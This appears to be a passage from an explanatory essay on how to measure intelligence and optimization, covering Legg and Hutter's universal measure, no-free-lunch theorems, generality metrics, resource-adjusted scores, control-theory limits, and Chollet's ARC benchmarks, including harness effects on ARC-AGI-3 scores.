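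The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there. An environment could be extremely complex and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

Performance on a single complex task hardly affects the score. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, chess would have a weight of about 10^−301, so Deep Blue's skill at it would add practically nothing. Legg and Hutter accept this and rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program. They are also unsure whether a person would outscore some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from the senses.

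AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, weights each one by its complexity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It gets the highest possible score because the measure uses the same weights.

### Estimating the score

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of these may run for a very long time before producing anything, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop.

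One way around this is to use a measure of complexity that also takes running time into account. The C-test, an earlier test made up of letter sequences, does this. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9, and harder sequences have 12 or 14. People have taken the test, with plausible results. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that the test-taker only predicts a sequence and never acts on an environment.

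In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generate environments by writing programs at random. A string of random bits starts with any particular n-bit program with probability 2^−n, so short programs turn up more often. The agent's estimated score is its average reward over the sampled environments. This average counts every program that produces a given environment, but the shortest contributes the most.

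They used a tiny programming language with eight basic symbols and added an instruction for producing random symbols. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

Most of the agents took 10,000 of these tests. With 100,000 rounds in each environment, they finished in the order that Legg and Veness expected. From worst to best, they were random action, a program that only tracked each action's average reward, three increasingly capable learning algorithms, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter runs, MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn.

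Almost 40 per cent of the programs in the sample had ten symbols or fewer, and those with fewer than five weren't very interesting. By about 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. A high score is evidence of general learning ability, but few of these environments resemble tasks people would want a system to do.

### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose there are only three environments. A specialist scores 1 in the first and 0 in the other two, while a generalist scores 0.6 in all three.

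| Weights of the three environments | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The specialist wins whenever the first environment has more than 60 per cent of the weight. That environment has twice the weight of each of the others in the first row, and eight times the weight in the second. This fourfold difference corresponds to only two bits of program length.

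Program lengths depend on the programming language, or formally on the reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Legg and Veness point out that a language like Lisp, which is built around lists, gives more weight to environments that lists can describe compactly. Prolog, which is built around logical rules, favours environments with a logical structure.

Changing the language changes program lengths by only a limited amount, because a program in one language can run in the other with a translator attached. If the translator is 100 bits long, no program needs to grow by more than 100 bits. This limit is enough for many results about complexity, but it still allows a weight to shrink by a factor of 2^100.

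Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much this matters. They use a slightly broader class of environments and give less weight to later rewards, so that scores still lie between 0 and 1. A universal prior gives every environment in the class a weight above zero, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. They prove two results about such priors:

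- For any version of AIXI and any number ε above zero, there is a universal prior under which that agent scores at most ε, although the best possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- For any computable agent and any ε above zero, there is a universal prior under which that agent scores within ε of the best possible score.

The proof of the first result uses an environment where rewards depend only on the agent's first action. If the agent takes the action that AIXI would take, it goes to "hell", where the reward is always 0. Any other action leads to "heaven", where the reward is always 1. If this environment has 99 per cent of the weight and the original weighting has the other 1 per cent, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. The same method can rank either of two agents above the other, as long as they always start with different actions.

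The second result uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a particular rule, but gives it zero reward forever once it breaks the rule. With enough weight on this environment, the best policy is to follow the rule unless the expected reward for doing so is close to zero. The rule can be "do nothing", in which case an agent that does nothing gets nearly the highest possible score.

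AIXI can't correct this by learning either. If its own prior contains such a threat, it may never try the action that would show the threat to be empty. Leike and Hutter describe a rule that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong. A version of AIXI that follows this rule because of the threat will be right a third of the time, which is worse than guessing. An ordinary sequence predictor doesn't have this problem because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted, while an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes.

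One reply is that these priors are contrived, and that a natural reference machine would give sensible results. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that changing the machine could change the ranking, but expected the effect to be small for highly capable agents and simple machines. Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". The physicist Markus Müller imagined switching repeatedly between machines, with shorter translators making a switch more likely. The share of time spent on each machine could have served as its neutral weight if it had settled down, but he found that it doesn't.

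Another proposal is to allow only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that someone still has to choose the standard machine. Their own constructions suggest that requiring short translators may not protect much either. If a rigged machine makes AIXI follow a rule whenever the rule's expected reward is above 1/1,000, the translator from the standard machine's programs is only 10 bits long. The translator in the other direction has to include the rule, but the rule can be very short, such as "do nothing".

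Legg and Veness give a more practical reply. They changed the number of symbols in their language and the order of its outputs, and got much the same ranking each time. They accept that bad reference machines exist, and describe their own test as a single data point. The first language they tried gave sensible results, which is encouraging, but they tested only minor variations of it.

They also suggest a more complex reference machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge would be about as likely in the test as it is in reality. This would make the scores more useful, but it would be far harder to build. It would also abandon the idea of deriving the weights from simplicity alone. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects that idea. It supports using a wide range of environments but not using Occam's razor to justify the formula.

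The proofs show only that some weightings give absurd rankings, so reasonable weightings may still agree. In the three-environment example, an agent that scored 1, 0.6 and 0.6 would not rank below the specialist under any weighting. We could therefore compare agents without weights by calling one better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

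Leike and Hutter prove that no agent is better than another by this comparison if the set includes all computable environments. Suppose agent B were better than agent A in this sense. The two would have to act differently in some situation. We can design an environment that leads to that situation, then gives a reward of 1 forever after A's choice and 0 forever after B's. B does worse than A in that environment, which contradicts the assumption. An unweighted comparison can therefore only work on a narrower set of environments, and choosing that set is much like choosing weights.

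### No free lunch

An evaluator can give every problem the same weight if there are finitely many, but this makes all search methods equally good. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997).

Their theorems concern methods that look for a good point by testing one point after another, without testing any point twice. A problem is a function that assigns a value to each point, and both the points and the possible values are finite in number. The main theorem is that for any two methods and any number of tests m:

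the sum, over all functions f, of P(values seen | f, m, method 1) = the sum, over all functions f, of P(values seen | f, m, method 2)

Here P is the probability that a method sees a given sequence of values in its first m tests. Since the totals are the same for every sequence, any score based on the values seen, such as the best value found, has the same average for every method.

Suppose three closed boxes each contain either a 0 or a 1, and the aim is to find a 1. Whichever box we open first contains a 1 in four of the eight possible arrangements. If we open two boxes, we find at least one 1 in six of the eight. Using the first result to choose the second box doesn't help, because when all eight arrangements count equally, we can't infer anything about one box from the contents of another.

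If we know that the numbers never decrease from left to right, only four arrangements remain: 000, 001, 011 and 111. Opening the right-hand box first now finds a 1 in three of the four arrangements, while opening the left-hand box first finds a 1 in only one of them. One method is better than the other because we have ruled out some of the problems.

The theorem is not in dispute, but its relevance to the real world is. A uniform average consists almost entirely of problems with no pattern to find. With 100 boxes there are 2^100 arrangements, and fewer than 1 in 500 has a description at least 10 bits shorter than a plain list of the contents. Real problems usually have much more structure. For example, moving a telescope's lens slightly normally changes the image only slightly, so each test provides information about nearby positions.

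Bruce Edmonds argues that the no free lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight environments equally. They accept that someone might prove a more general theorem that limits how well any computable agent can score, and say their definition might then be too broad.

Stuart Armstrong raises the same possibility in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014). He finds the existing theorems uninteresting because nobody needs an intelligence that does well in all environments, only in most of them. But "most" also depends on how the environments are weighted. If every function counts equally, most are patternless, and no method does better than another on average.

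The theorem shows that no search method can be better than another without assumptions about the problems. A method can still be better on the problems that people or animals actually face, since these are a tiny and unusual selection from all possible problems. It is uncertain how to describe that selection. One proposal is to give more weight to problems that short programs can describe, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer this to any other non-uniform weighting.

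### Scoring breadth separately

A system that is moderately good at everything can have the same average score as one that is excellent at a few things. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) proposes definitions inspired by universal intelligence but closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which is partly general and partly specialized. It also proposes a separate measure of how general a system's intelligence is, intended to distinguish rigorously between general and narrow AI.

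He calls this quality intellectual breadth. We can illustrate it with entropy, Shannon's measure of how evenly something is spread, calculated from the share of its total score that an agent earned in each environment. The specialist in the earlier example earned its whole score in one environment, so its entropy is 0 bits. The generalist earned a third of its score in each, so its entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. An agent that scores only 0.01 everywhere also gets 1.58 bits, so breadth needs to go alongside a measure of strength. Even two numbers may not be enough, since Goertzel (2021) argues in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* that no number or list of numbers captures intelligence as a whole. He treats skill at achieving goals as one aspect that can be measured, along with others such as joy and growth.

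*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) defines breadth in terms of difficulty. By this definition, a fully general agent can do every kind of task up to some level of difficulty, however low. A simple assistant that handles every easy request and no hard ones would be very general but not very capable.

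They illustrate this with two agents that each answer 15 of 24 questions correctly. By their definition, the second agent is more general because it answers the easy questions consistently and fails mainly on the harder ones. The first agent gets every question of one type wrong, including the easy ones. It looks more general because its scores are more even across the six tasks the questions belong to, but the tasks mix question types, which hides this failure.

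One way to measure an agent's capability and generality is to plot its success rate at each level of difficulty. The area under the curve is the agent's capability. Generality is 1 divided by the curve's spread, and it is highest when the agent succeeds at everything up to some difficulty and fails at everything beyond it.

If a curve only falls, from 1 to 0, we can think of the agent as having a breaking point that varies between kinds of task. The average breaking point equals the area under the curve, and the standard deviation of the breaking points is a natural measure of the spread. The table shows three invented agents.

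| What the agent can do | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Every task up to difficulty 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Every task up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Half the kinds of task up to difficulty 10, none of the others | 5 | 5 |

The first two agents are as general as possible, though the second is far more capable. The third is as capable as the second but much less general, with a score of 1/5.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the two measures to people, other animals and AI systems on a range of cognitive and perceptual tests. On 25 letter-series problems, one human participant was more general than a computer program but less capable. The program's success rate rose and fell as the problems got harder, while the person's fell more smoothly. On another benchmark, simple learning algorithms were about as capable as people and more general. They were general only in that they handled the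 benchmark's easier items consistently, which doesn't mean they could do anything outside it.

Across the tests, some very specialized agents were highly capable and some general ones were not. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists attribute to a general factor, *g*. According to an old hypothesis, *g* explains less of the variation among more able people, so generality might level off as capability rises. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rarely saw this in their groups of people, animals or machines. But *g* describes how scores vary within a population, while their measure describes a single individual, so the two findings aren't directly comparable.

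They also suggest why generality might evolve. Suppose an animal faces three equally common and equally rewarding situations, two easy and one hard. A species with limited brainpower will usually do better by handling the two easy ones than by handling only the hard one. They argue that, in general, an agent with limited resources benefits from being both capable and general when the problems it faces are equally likely.

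The method's main weakness is that its results depend on how we measure difficulty. We could use a property of the task, such as the number of steps it takes, or the share of some population that fails at it. Most people find it hard to multiply two ten-digit numbers and easy to recognize a cup. A pocket calculator can multiply the numbers but can't recognize the cup, so it would look very erratic on a scale based on human failures. On a scale based on the number of arithmetic operations needed, recognizing a cup would be the harder task, and the calculator's results would look much more orderly. The tester no longer has to choose weights but does have to choose a difficulty scale, which can affect the results just as much.

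### Whether anything is generally intelligent

Some researchers doubt that "general intelligence" describes anything real, and even people who use the term admit that it is imprecise. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI, acknowledges that there is no mature formal theory of generality.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argues that people are far less general than AIXI. If we had to predict the behaviour of complicated computer programs picked at random, we would probably do very badly. The *g* factor doesn't contradict this, since it only shows that different human abilities tend to go together. Armstrong still thought general intelligence was possible, but suspected it might be much harder to achieve than people assumed, and that specialists might outperform generalists.

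He imagined rating an intelligence from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific ability, and multiplying the ratings to get its overall power. Multiplication favours balance, because one very low rating greatly lowers the product. But suppose the three intelligences in the table are equally hard to build.

| Social, spatial and scientific ratings | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
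| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

Anyone who wanted the most power for the effort would build the most specialized of the three. Armstrong also assumed that specialists don't combine well, since otherwise someone could join a social expert to a spatial one and get the benefits of both. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that specialists could give more power for the effort.

Part of his evidence was that computers had mastered chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without general intelligence. That evidence has weakened since 2014, because a single language model can now translate, write programs and answer questions on most subjects.

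Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, drew the opposite conclusion from evolution. People can specialize in chemical engineering, programming and hundreds of other fields, none of which any species evolved to do. Dai asked why evolution didn't fill these niches with specialists first, if specialists are so much easier to produce. Armstrong replied that most animal intelligence is highly specialized, and that human success might show only that a little understanding and planning can achieve a lot. Another reader suggested that the most general part of the human mind may be its ability to acquire specialized skills.

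Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for two standards. No person does well in every computable environment, and neither would any machine that anyone could build. But people can still succeed at a far wider range of practical tasks than a chess program or a spider can.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that tests of machine intelligence often combine three assumptions: that a system should do well on many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks is the right one to test, and that a real property called intelligence explains the results. They propose keeping only the first, generality, and dropping the concept of intelligence. As evidence against the other two assumptions, they report that language models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles don't closely match people's preferences between the models' answers, or the models' results on practical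 tasks.

Dhar and colleagues define generality as a system's expected performance on a task drawn from some distribution. This definition has the same form as Legg and Hutter's measure but doesn't specify how to weight the tasks. They add that an average isn't enough, because one system may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. They therefore also use 1 divided by the spread of the success curve, but their formula for the spread is seriously flawed because it can give a more reliable agent a lower generality score. An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 10 scores 0.11, while one that solves only half the tasks at each difficulty up to 10 scores 0.15. This happens because the formula measures how widely an agent's successes are spread over the difficulty scale, not how sharply its success rate falls.

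Dhar and colleagues also imagine three engineers who design robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer optimizes for all three games. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter and builds a robot that can't play polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and fails because the games have incompatible requirements. They use the example to show that we can aim for generality without assuming a fixed set of tasks or an underlying ability. This seems logically right, but the first engineer's robot can play polo only because polo was on the list from the start. If the games had been handball, badminton and chess, the same engineer would have built a different robot.

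## What the result cost: time, computation, data and earlier design

Anyone can open a safe with a six-digit code by trying all million codes. At ten seconds a try, this takes up to 116 days. The result scores 19.9 bits, the same as when a locksmith finds the code in ten minutes. Exhaustive search is therefore hard to beat in a comparison that ignores the resources used.

One way to include time in the score is to set a deadline. If the safe has to be open within an hour, someone trying codes one after another gets through 360 of them and succeeds about once in 2,800 attempts. But a machine that tries codes ten times as fast will succeed ten times as often with the same method, so the score depends on both the method and the equipment. Comparing methods therefore requires some way of accounting for the equipment.

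### Dividing by the resources used

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky proposed measuring a system's optimization in bits and dividing by the resources it used. He had once heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a machine's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory input. This reminded him of a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra that we should count lines of code as lines spent, not lines produced.

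The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources made little sense. In his reply, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky agreed that the method was very naive and gave an example. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second was probably much better designed.

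Comparing each mind with blind search shows how much the minds differ. A blind search needs 2^40 tries on average to hit a 40-bit target and 2^80 to hit an 80-bit target, which is 2^40 times as many. In the table, each try counts as one operation.

| | First mind | Second mind |
|---|---|---|
| Bits achieved | 40 | 80 |
| Operations used | 1 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Bits per trillion operations | 40 | 40 |
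| Tries a blind search would need | 1.1 trillion | 1.2 trillion trillion |
| Blind tries ÷ operations used | 1.1 | 600 billion |

The first mind does about as well as random guessing, while each operation of the second does the work of 600 billion guesses. Dividing bits by operations hides this difference because bits are on a logarithmic scale and operations are a plain count. Doubling the number of random guesses adds only about one bit, so a blind search gets fewer bits per operation the longer it runs, even though its method stays the same.

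We can avoid this by taking the logarithm of the resources used too and subtracting it from the bits. The first mind then scores 0.1 and the second 39.1. A blind search that keeps its best guess averages about 1, however long it runs.

### Measuring the saving over blind search

Robert Chis-Ciure and the biologist Michael Levin (2025) proposed a ratio of this kind for living things. They divide the resources a blind search would use by the resources the organism uses, and take the base-ten logarithm. On this scale, the two minds would score 0.04 and 11.8. Their biological examples are amoebae that crawl towards a chemical and flatworms that regrow their heads in a barium solution.

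The amoeba is compared with a blind searcher that follows a random walk, changing direction at every step. A random walk takes about 10,000 steps to get 100 steps away from its start, while an amoeba that crawled straight there would take 100. The ratio is 100, so the amoeba would score 2. It would score higher if the blind searcher had to find one particular spot at that distance.

For the flatworm, the baseline matters far more. Suppose a worm has to change the activity of ten particular genes out of 20,000. A searcher that tried whole sets of ten would have to go through about 3 × 10^36 of them. If changing each gene helped a little by itself, a searcher could test the genes one at a time and finish in 20,000 trials. These invented figures differ by 32 points on the logarithmic scale, though the worm does the same thing in both cases. A high score could therefore mean that the organism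 searches well, or that the problem was much easier than the baseline assumed.

The unit used to measure effort also needs care. Counting steps treats a step by the amoeba as equal to a step by the random walk, even though steering takes extra energy. Counting guesses causes the same problem for the two minds, because checking one guess usually takes many operations. If it took 1,000, both of their ratios would be 1,000 times larger, though the relative gap between them would stay the same.

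### Production functions and partial orderings

Hanson wanted to replace the single ratio with a production function, which gives a system's output on a task for every combination of inputs. The table shows two hypothetical programs that shorten a courier's daily route.

| Computing time | Distance saved by planner A | Distance saved by planner B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 km | 5 km |
| 10 minutes | 40 km | 38 km |
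| 100 minutes | 42 km | 60 km |

Dividing kilometres saved by minutes of running time gives planner A its best score, 30, after one minute. Judged by that score, planner A should run no longer, even if the courier had all night. The full table is a better guide because it shows that A is the better choice when time is short and B is better otherwise. Hanson suggested looking at how much output changes when an input changes. Between 10 and 100 minutes, planner A saves another 2 kilometres and planner B another 22.

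Yudkowsky replied that this also divides output by resources, only in smaller pieces, and asked whether it was much less naive. For the courier it clearly is, because we can use the extra output to decide whether to keep the computer running. A commenter similarly noted that nobody knows what the first of the two minds would achieve with two trillion operations, or the second with one trillion, and suggested treating the ability to use extra resources as a separate quality.

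Yudkowsky's main doubts were about what to put in the table. Resources such as processor time come in interchangeable units, but ideas and designs usually don't, and two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Economists can use market prices to compare different things on one scale. Yudkowsky objected that this leaves the valuation to hedge funds, and that a society with stupid hedge funds will get stupid valuations. We also can't use prices to measure how intelligent a whole economy is, because the economy sets them.

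A system's own trade-offs aren't enough to determine the relative value of its resources. If a program would give up two units of processor time for one unit of memory, a unit of memory may be twice as valuable for the task as a unit of processor time, or the program may be wasting half its processor time. An observer would have to know how well the program works before using its choices to value its resources.

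He concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another only if it does better with the same resources. Planner A ranks above planner B when both have one minute and below it when both have 100 minutes, so neither is better overall. A partial ordering also can't rank a program that needs less time against one that needs less memory, unless someone decides how much memory a minute is worth.

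### What an observation can buy

Information about the current situation is also a resource, but a count of operations doesn't include it. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much this information can help. They measure control by how much it reduces a system's entropy, which here means the uncertainty about its state. Entropy is 3 bits if eight states are equally likely and 0 if one state is certain.

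Engineers distinguish open-loop control, which acts without looking at the system, from closed-loop control, which looks first. The theorem is:

entropy reduction with observation ≤ largest entropy reduction without observation + mutual information

The mutual information is the number of bits that the controller's action reveals about the system's starting state. It is zero if the controller acts without observing the system.

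Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with a single bit that a controller can either flip or leave alone. A lamp with one switch works the same way. Suppose the lamp is equally likely to be on or off. If someone can't see it, the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off whether or not they press the switch, so they remove no uncertainty. If they can see it, they can press the switch only when the lamp is on, so it always ends up off and they have removed 1 bit of uncertainty by observing 1 bit.

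Less reliable observations allow a smaller reduction in uncertainty. If a sensor reports the lamp's state correctly 90 per cent of the time, its reports carry 0.53 bits of information. Someone who relies on it to turn the lamp off will succeed 90 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp's state. They have removed 0.53 bits of uncertainty, the same amount of information they got from the sensor.

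Observation is unnecessary if the available actions already bring different starting states to the same result. With a separate "off" button, someone in another room can turn the lamp off without knowing whether it was on. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a LessWrong post from December 2025 that applies the theorem to optimization, compares earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs reduce all sound without detecting it. The headphones have to detect incoming sound to produce the opposite wave, but this also allows them to let voices through.

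Controlling a chaotic system requires a constant supply of information, because small differences between states grow and uncertainty returns after each correction. Suppose that every available action doubles any error in an object's position. To keep the object within a one-centimetre interval, a controller has to measure its position to within half a centimetre at every step, which requires one bit per step for as long as the control lasts. Robustness can therefore create a continuing need for information that isn't apparent from one successful run.

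### A guessing game

The LessWrong post illustrates the theorem with a game. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings at random, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000; otherwise it outputs its own string. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible and may see some of the computer's digits before choosing.

| Digits seen | Uncertainty left in the output, in bits | Reduction from the previous row |
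|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.83 |

The first digit is nearly useless, because a player who has seen it still guesses wrong 15 times in 16. The fifth digit removes 2.83 bits. The theorem allows this because it limits the total reduction, not the reduction from each new observation.

The theorem also lets us infer from what a system achieves that it has information. In this game, the largest reduction without observation is 1 bit, which a player gets by always entering 11111 when the computer chooses only between 00000 and 11111. Someone who watched a player reduce the uncertainty from 5 bits to 2.83 could conclude that the player's choices carried at least 1.17 bits about the computer's string. They actually carried 4 bits, so the conclusion is correct but weak.

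The inference doesn't work in reverse. A player could see all five digits and always enter the opposite of each one. The choices would carry 5 bits of information about the digits but would never match them, so the player would do worse than someone guessing at random.

In the theorem, the controller without observation gets its most favourable starting conditions, which may differ from those the other controller faced. Without this allowance, the limit fails. Suppose a player knows that the secret string is one of two, and a wrong guess makes the computer output one of the 31 other strings at random. Observing one bit identifies the string and removes all the uncertainty, which was 1 bit. A player who has to guess is wrong half the time and leaves 3.48 bits of uncertainty. The single observed bit therefore makes a difference of 3.48 bits compared with guessing from the same position.

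Low uncertainty also doesn't guarantee success. Someone who always leaves the lamp on when the aim is to have it off removes as much entropy as someone who always turns it off. Touchette and Lloyd treat limiting entropy as only a prerequisite for control.

### How much one bit can unlock

The post discusses the theorem alongside John Wentworth's question of how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can unlock. The answer depends on what we count as a bit of optimization. One natural guess is that each observed bit adds at most one bit of optimization.

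We can count the bits of choice a system has over the outcome. With the lamp and its single switch, someone who can see the lamp has 1 bit, because they can choose whether it ends up on or off, while someone who can't see it has none, because nothing they do changes the odds.

A little information can give someone a much larger amount of choice over outcomes. Suppose a machine will write any million-bit message a user chooses, but only if the user enters the right 50-bit password. A user who has to guess will be right about once in 10^15 tries, and so has on average about a billionth of a bit of choice over what the machine writes. Learning the password raises this to a million bits, which is 20,000 times the number of bits learned.

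This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which is about uncertainty rather than the range of outcomes a controller could choose. A person who uses the password to write the same message every time removes a limited amount of uncertainty, even though they could have written any of 2^1,000,000 messages.

Some facts about nature, like the code to a lock, give a lot of control for their length, though such facts may be rare. A chemist who knows which catalyst helps turn nitrogen and hydrogen into ammonia can make enormous amounts of fertilizer. But this is knowledge of a general law, and the theorem's mutual information covers only the state of a particular system, such as what is in the tank, which the chemist still needs to know. Finding the catalyst also took a great deal of work, which the length of its name doesn't measure.

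### Work done in advance

A commenter on Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson compared two tasks. The first is to output ten million binary digits in which no two neighbours differ. Only two sequences qualify, all zeros and all ones, so the task is worth 9,999,999 bits. The second is to output ten million digits that sound like a pleasant song when played as a music file. Many more sequences qualify, so this task is worth fewer bits, yet it seems much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can do.

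Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because we see the short program immediately and don't notice the work of inventing it. If we had only a black box that output "right" or "wrong" for each complete sequence, the first task would be the harder one. Another commenter replied that a box that gave partial credit would make the task easy again, because a searcher could then fix the digits one at a time, in about ten million tests.

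The resources needed to find a solution thus depend on whether someone has already done part of the work. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky also suggested measuring how much earlier thinking it takes to get the same result with no more resources than the system uses. This measure would include the work of inventing the short program, but he didn't say how to calculate it.

When we know how much earlier work went into a system, we can divide it by the number of uses. Suppose a program takes 1,000 hours to write and a minute to run, and does a job that takes a person two hours. The person takes far less time for a single job, but the program takes less time in total if there are 505 jobs or more. Its efficiency therefore depends on how many jobs we expect it to do. For a lookup table of precomputed answers, nearly all of the work comes before the first use.

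### Chollet's measure

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that earlier design and training make skill a poor measure of intelligence. With unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, developers can "buy" any level of skill at a task. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The measure has four ingredients:

- Scope is the range of tasks that the comparison covers.
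- Priors are what the system already has when it starts to learn, including anything its designers built in.
- Experience is the information it receives while learning.
- Generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system learned from.

If we leave out the weights for different tasks and levels of skill, the central ratio is:

generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

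Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new card game, with a generalization difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.1. If one system needs 0.2 units of experience, its ratio is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. If the other needs 5.9, its ratio is 0.6 / (0.1 + 5.9) = 0.1. If the test contains only positions that both systems have already practised, the difficulty is zero, so both ratios are zero however well the systems play.

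An achievement that is good evidence of intelligence in a person can be poor evidence of it in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, probably using abilities that would help with other things. A chess program may have got its skill from its programmers. Chollet says that people who expect chess programs to be intelligent confuse the process of acquiring a skill with the skill itself.

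A fair comparison between a person and a machine should give both the same range of tasks, ensure they start with similar priors, and account for the experience each has had. Chollet designed a set of puzzles for this purpose, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The puzzles rely on a stated list of priors, such as the idea that the world contains objects, which he chose to be close to those people are born with.

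These requirements are hard to meet with a language model. The vast amount of text it was trained on counts as part of its priors if we treat the finished model as the learner, and as experience if we treat the training method as the learner. The text goes in the denominator either way, but nobody knows how much of it is relevant to a particular puzzle. The ratio also leaves out computing time and energy, which Chollet discusses separately.

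### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces static puzzles with interactive games. An agent gets no instructions and has to explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and plan its actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with a human baseline, so an agent that tried every possible move until something worked could finish a level and still score badly.

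Counting actions in the score penalizes a program for using more experience, because each action is a chance to learn how the game works. It doesn't penalize computation between actions, so a program could calculate for an hour before each move and lose no points.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September 2026 the model got very different scores on the same games with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game.

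| Harness | What carries over from one request to the next | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that the model chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | The model's hidden reasoning, with a compressed version of long conversations | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The difference is a little like that between two people working on a long puzzle, one who remembers their earlier thinking and one who forgets everything every few minutes and has to rely on a notebook. The person who forgets will spend much of the time working things out again.

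Token use and speed in the test fit this explanation. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, where both harnesses led to a solution of the same game at the same reasoning setting, the runs with the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and were about 3.66 times as fast. It also reports that Astra with the adapter still scored 96.7 per cent when its reasoning effort was set to "none". The higher score came from wasting less work, and more computation would have been a poor substitute.

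OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where retaining reasoning and compressing long conversations tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

Which score we assign to Astra depends on what we count as part of the system. There is a good case for including the adapter, because it manages memory without telling the model how to play, and someone who uses Astra for real work can have the same features. Human players also remember their own reasoning between moves. We have to include some harness, since the model can't play a game without one.

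The argument for using the standard harness is that it treats models from different companies alike. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW made this comparison in its launch coverage and later pointed out that it mixes a change of model with a change of harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The increase from 7.8 per cent is still large, and it is a better estimate of how much the model itself improved.

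A later report from Strands Agents, *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, gives that score for Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model whose official score was 30.16 per cent. Strands Agents makes the software kit for building agents that the report promotes, so the figure needs an independent check, which would have to establish whether the developers adjusted the harness after seeing the games. If they did, they did some of the work of solving the games themselves, much as the programmers did in Chollet's chess example.

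ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. During the games, Astra recorded the rules it had worked out, using a compact notation of its own. This is strong evidence that Astra can learn an unfamiliar game from little experience of it. It is weaker evidence of efficiency in Chollet's full sense, because the action count doesn't include what Astra had learned in training, and the $19,000 paid only for running it.

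## Natural selection and human designers

An engineer can usually say what a machine is for, so we can score the machine against that purpose. Nobody stated a purpose for wings or eyes before natural selection produced them. To compare natural selection with human designers, we therefore have to decide what counts as success for natural selection.

### Whether natural selection has a goal

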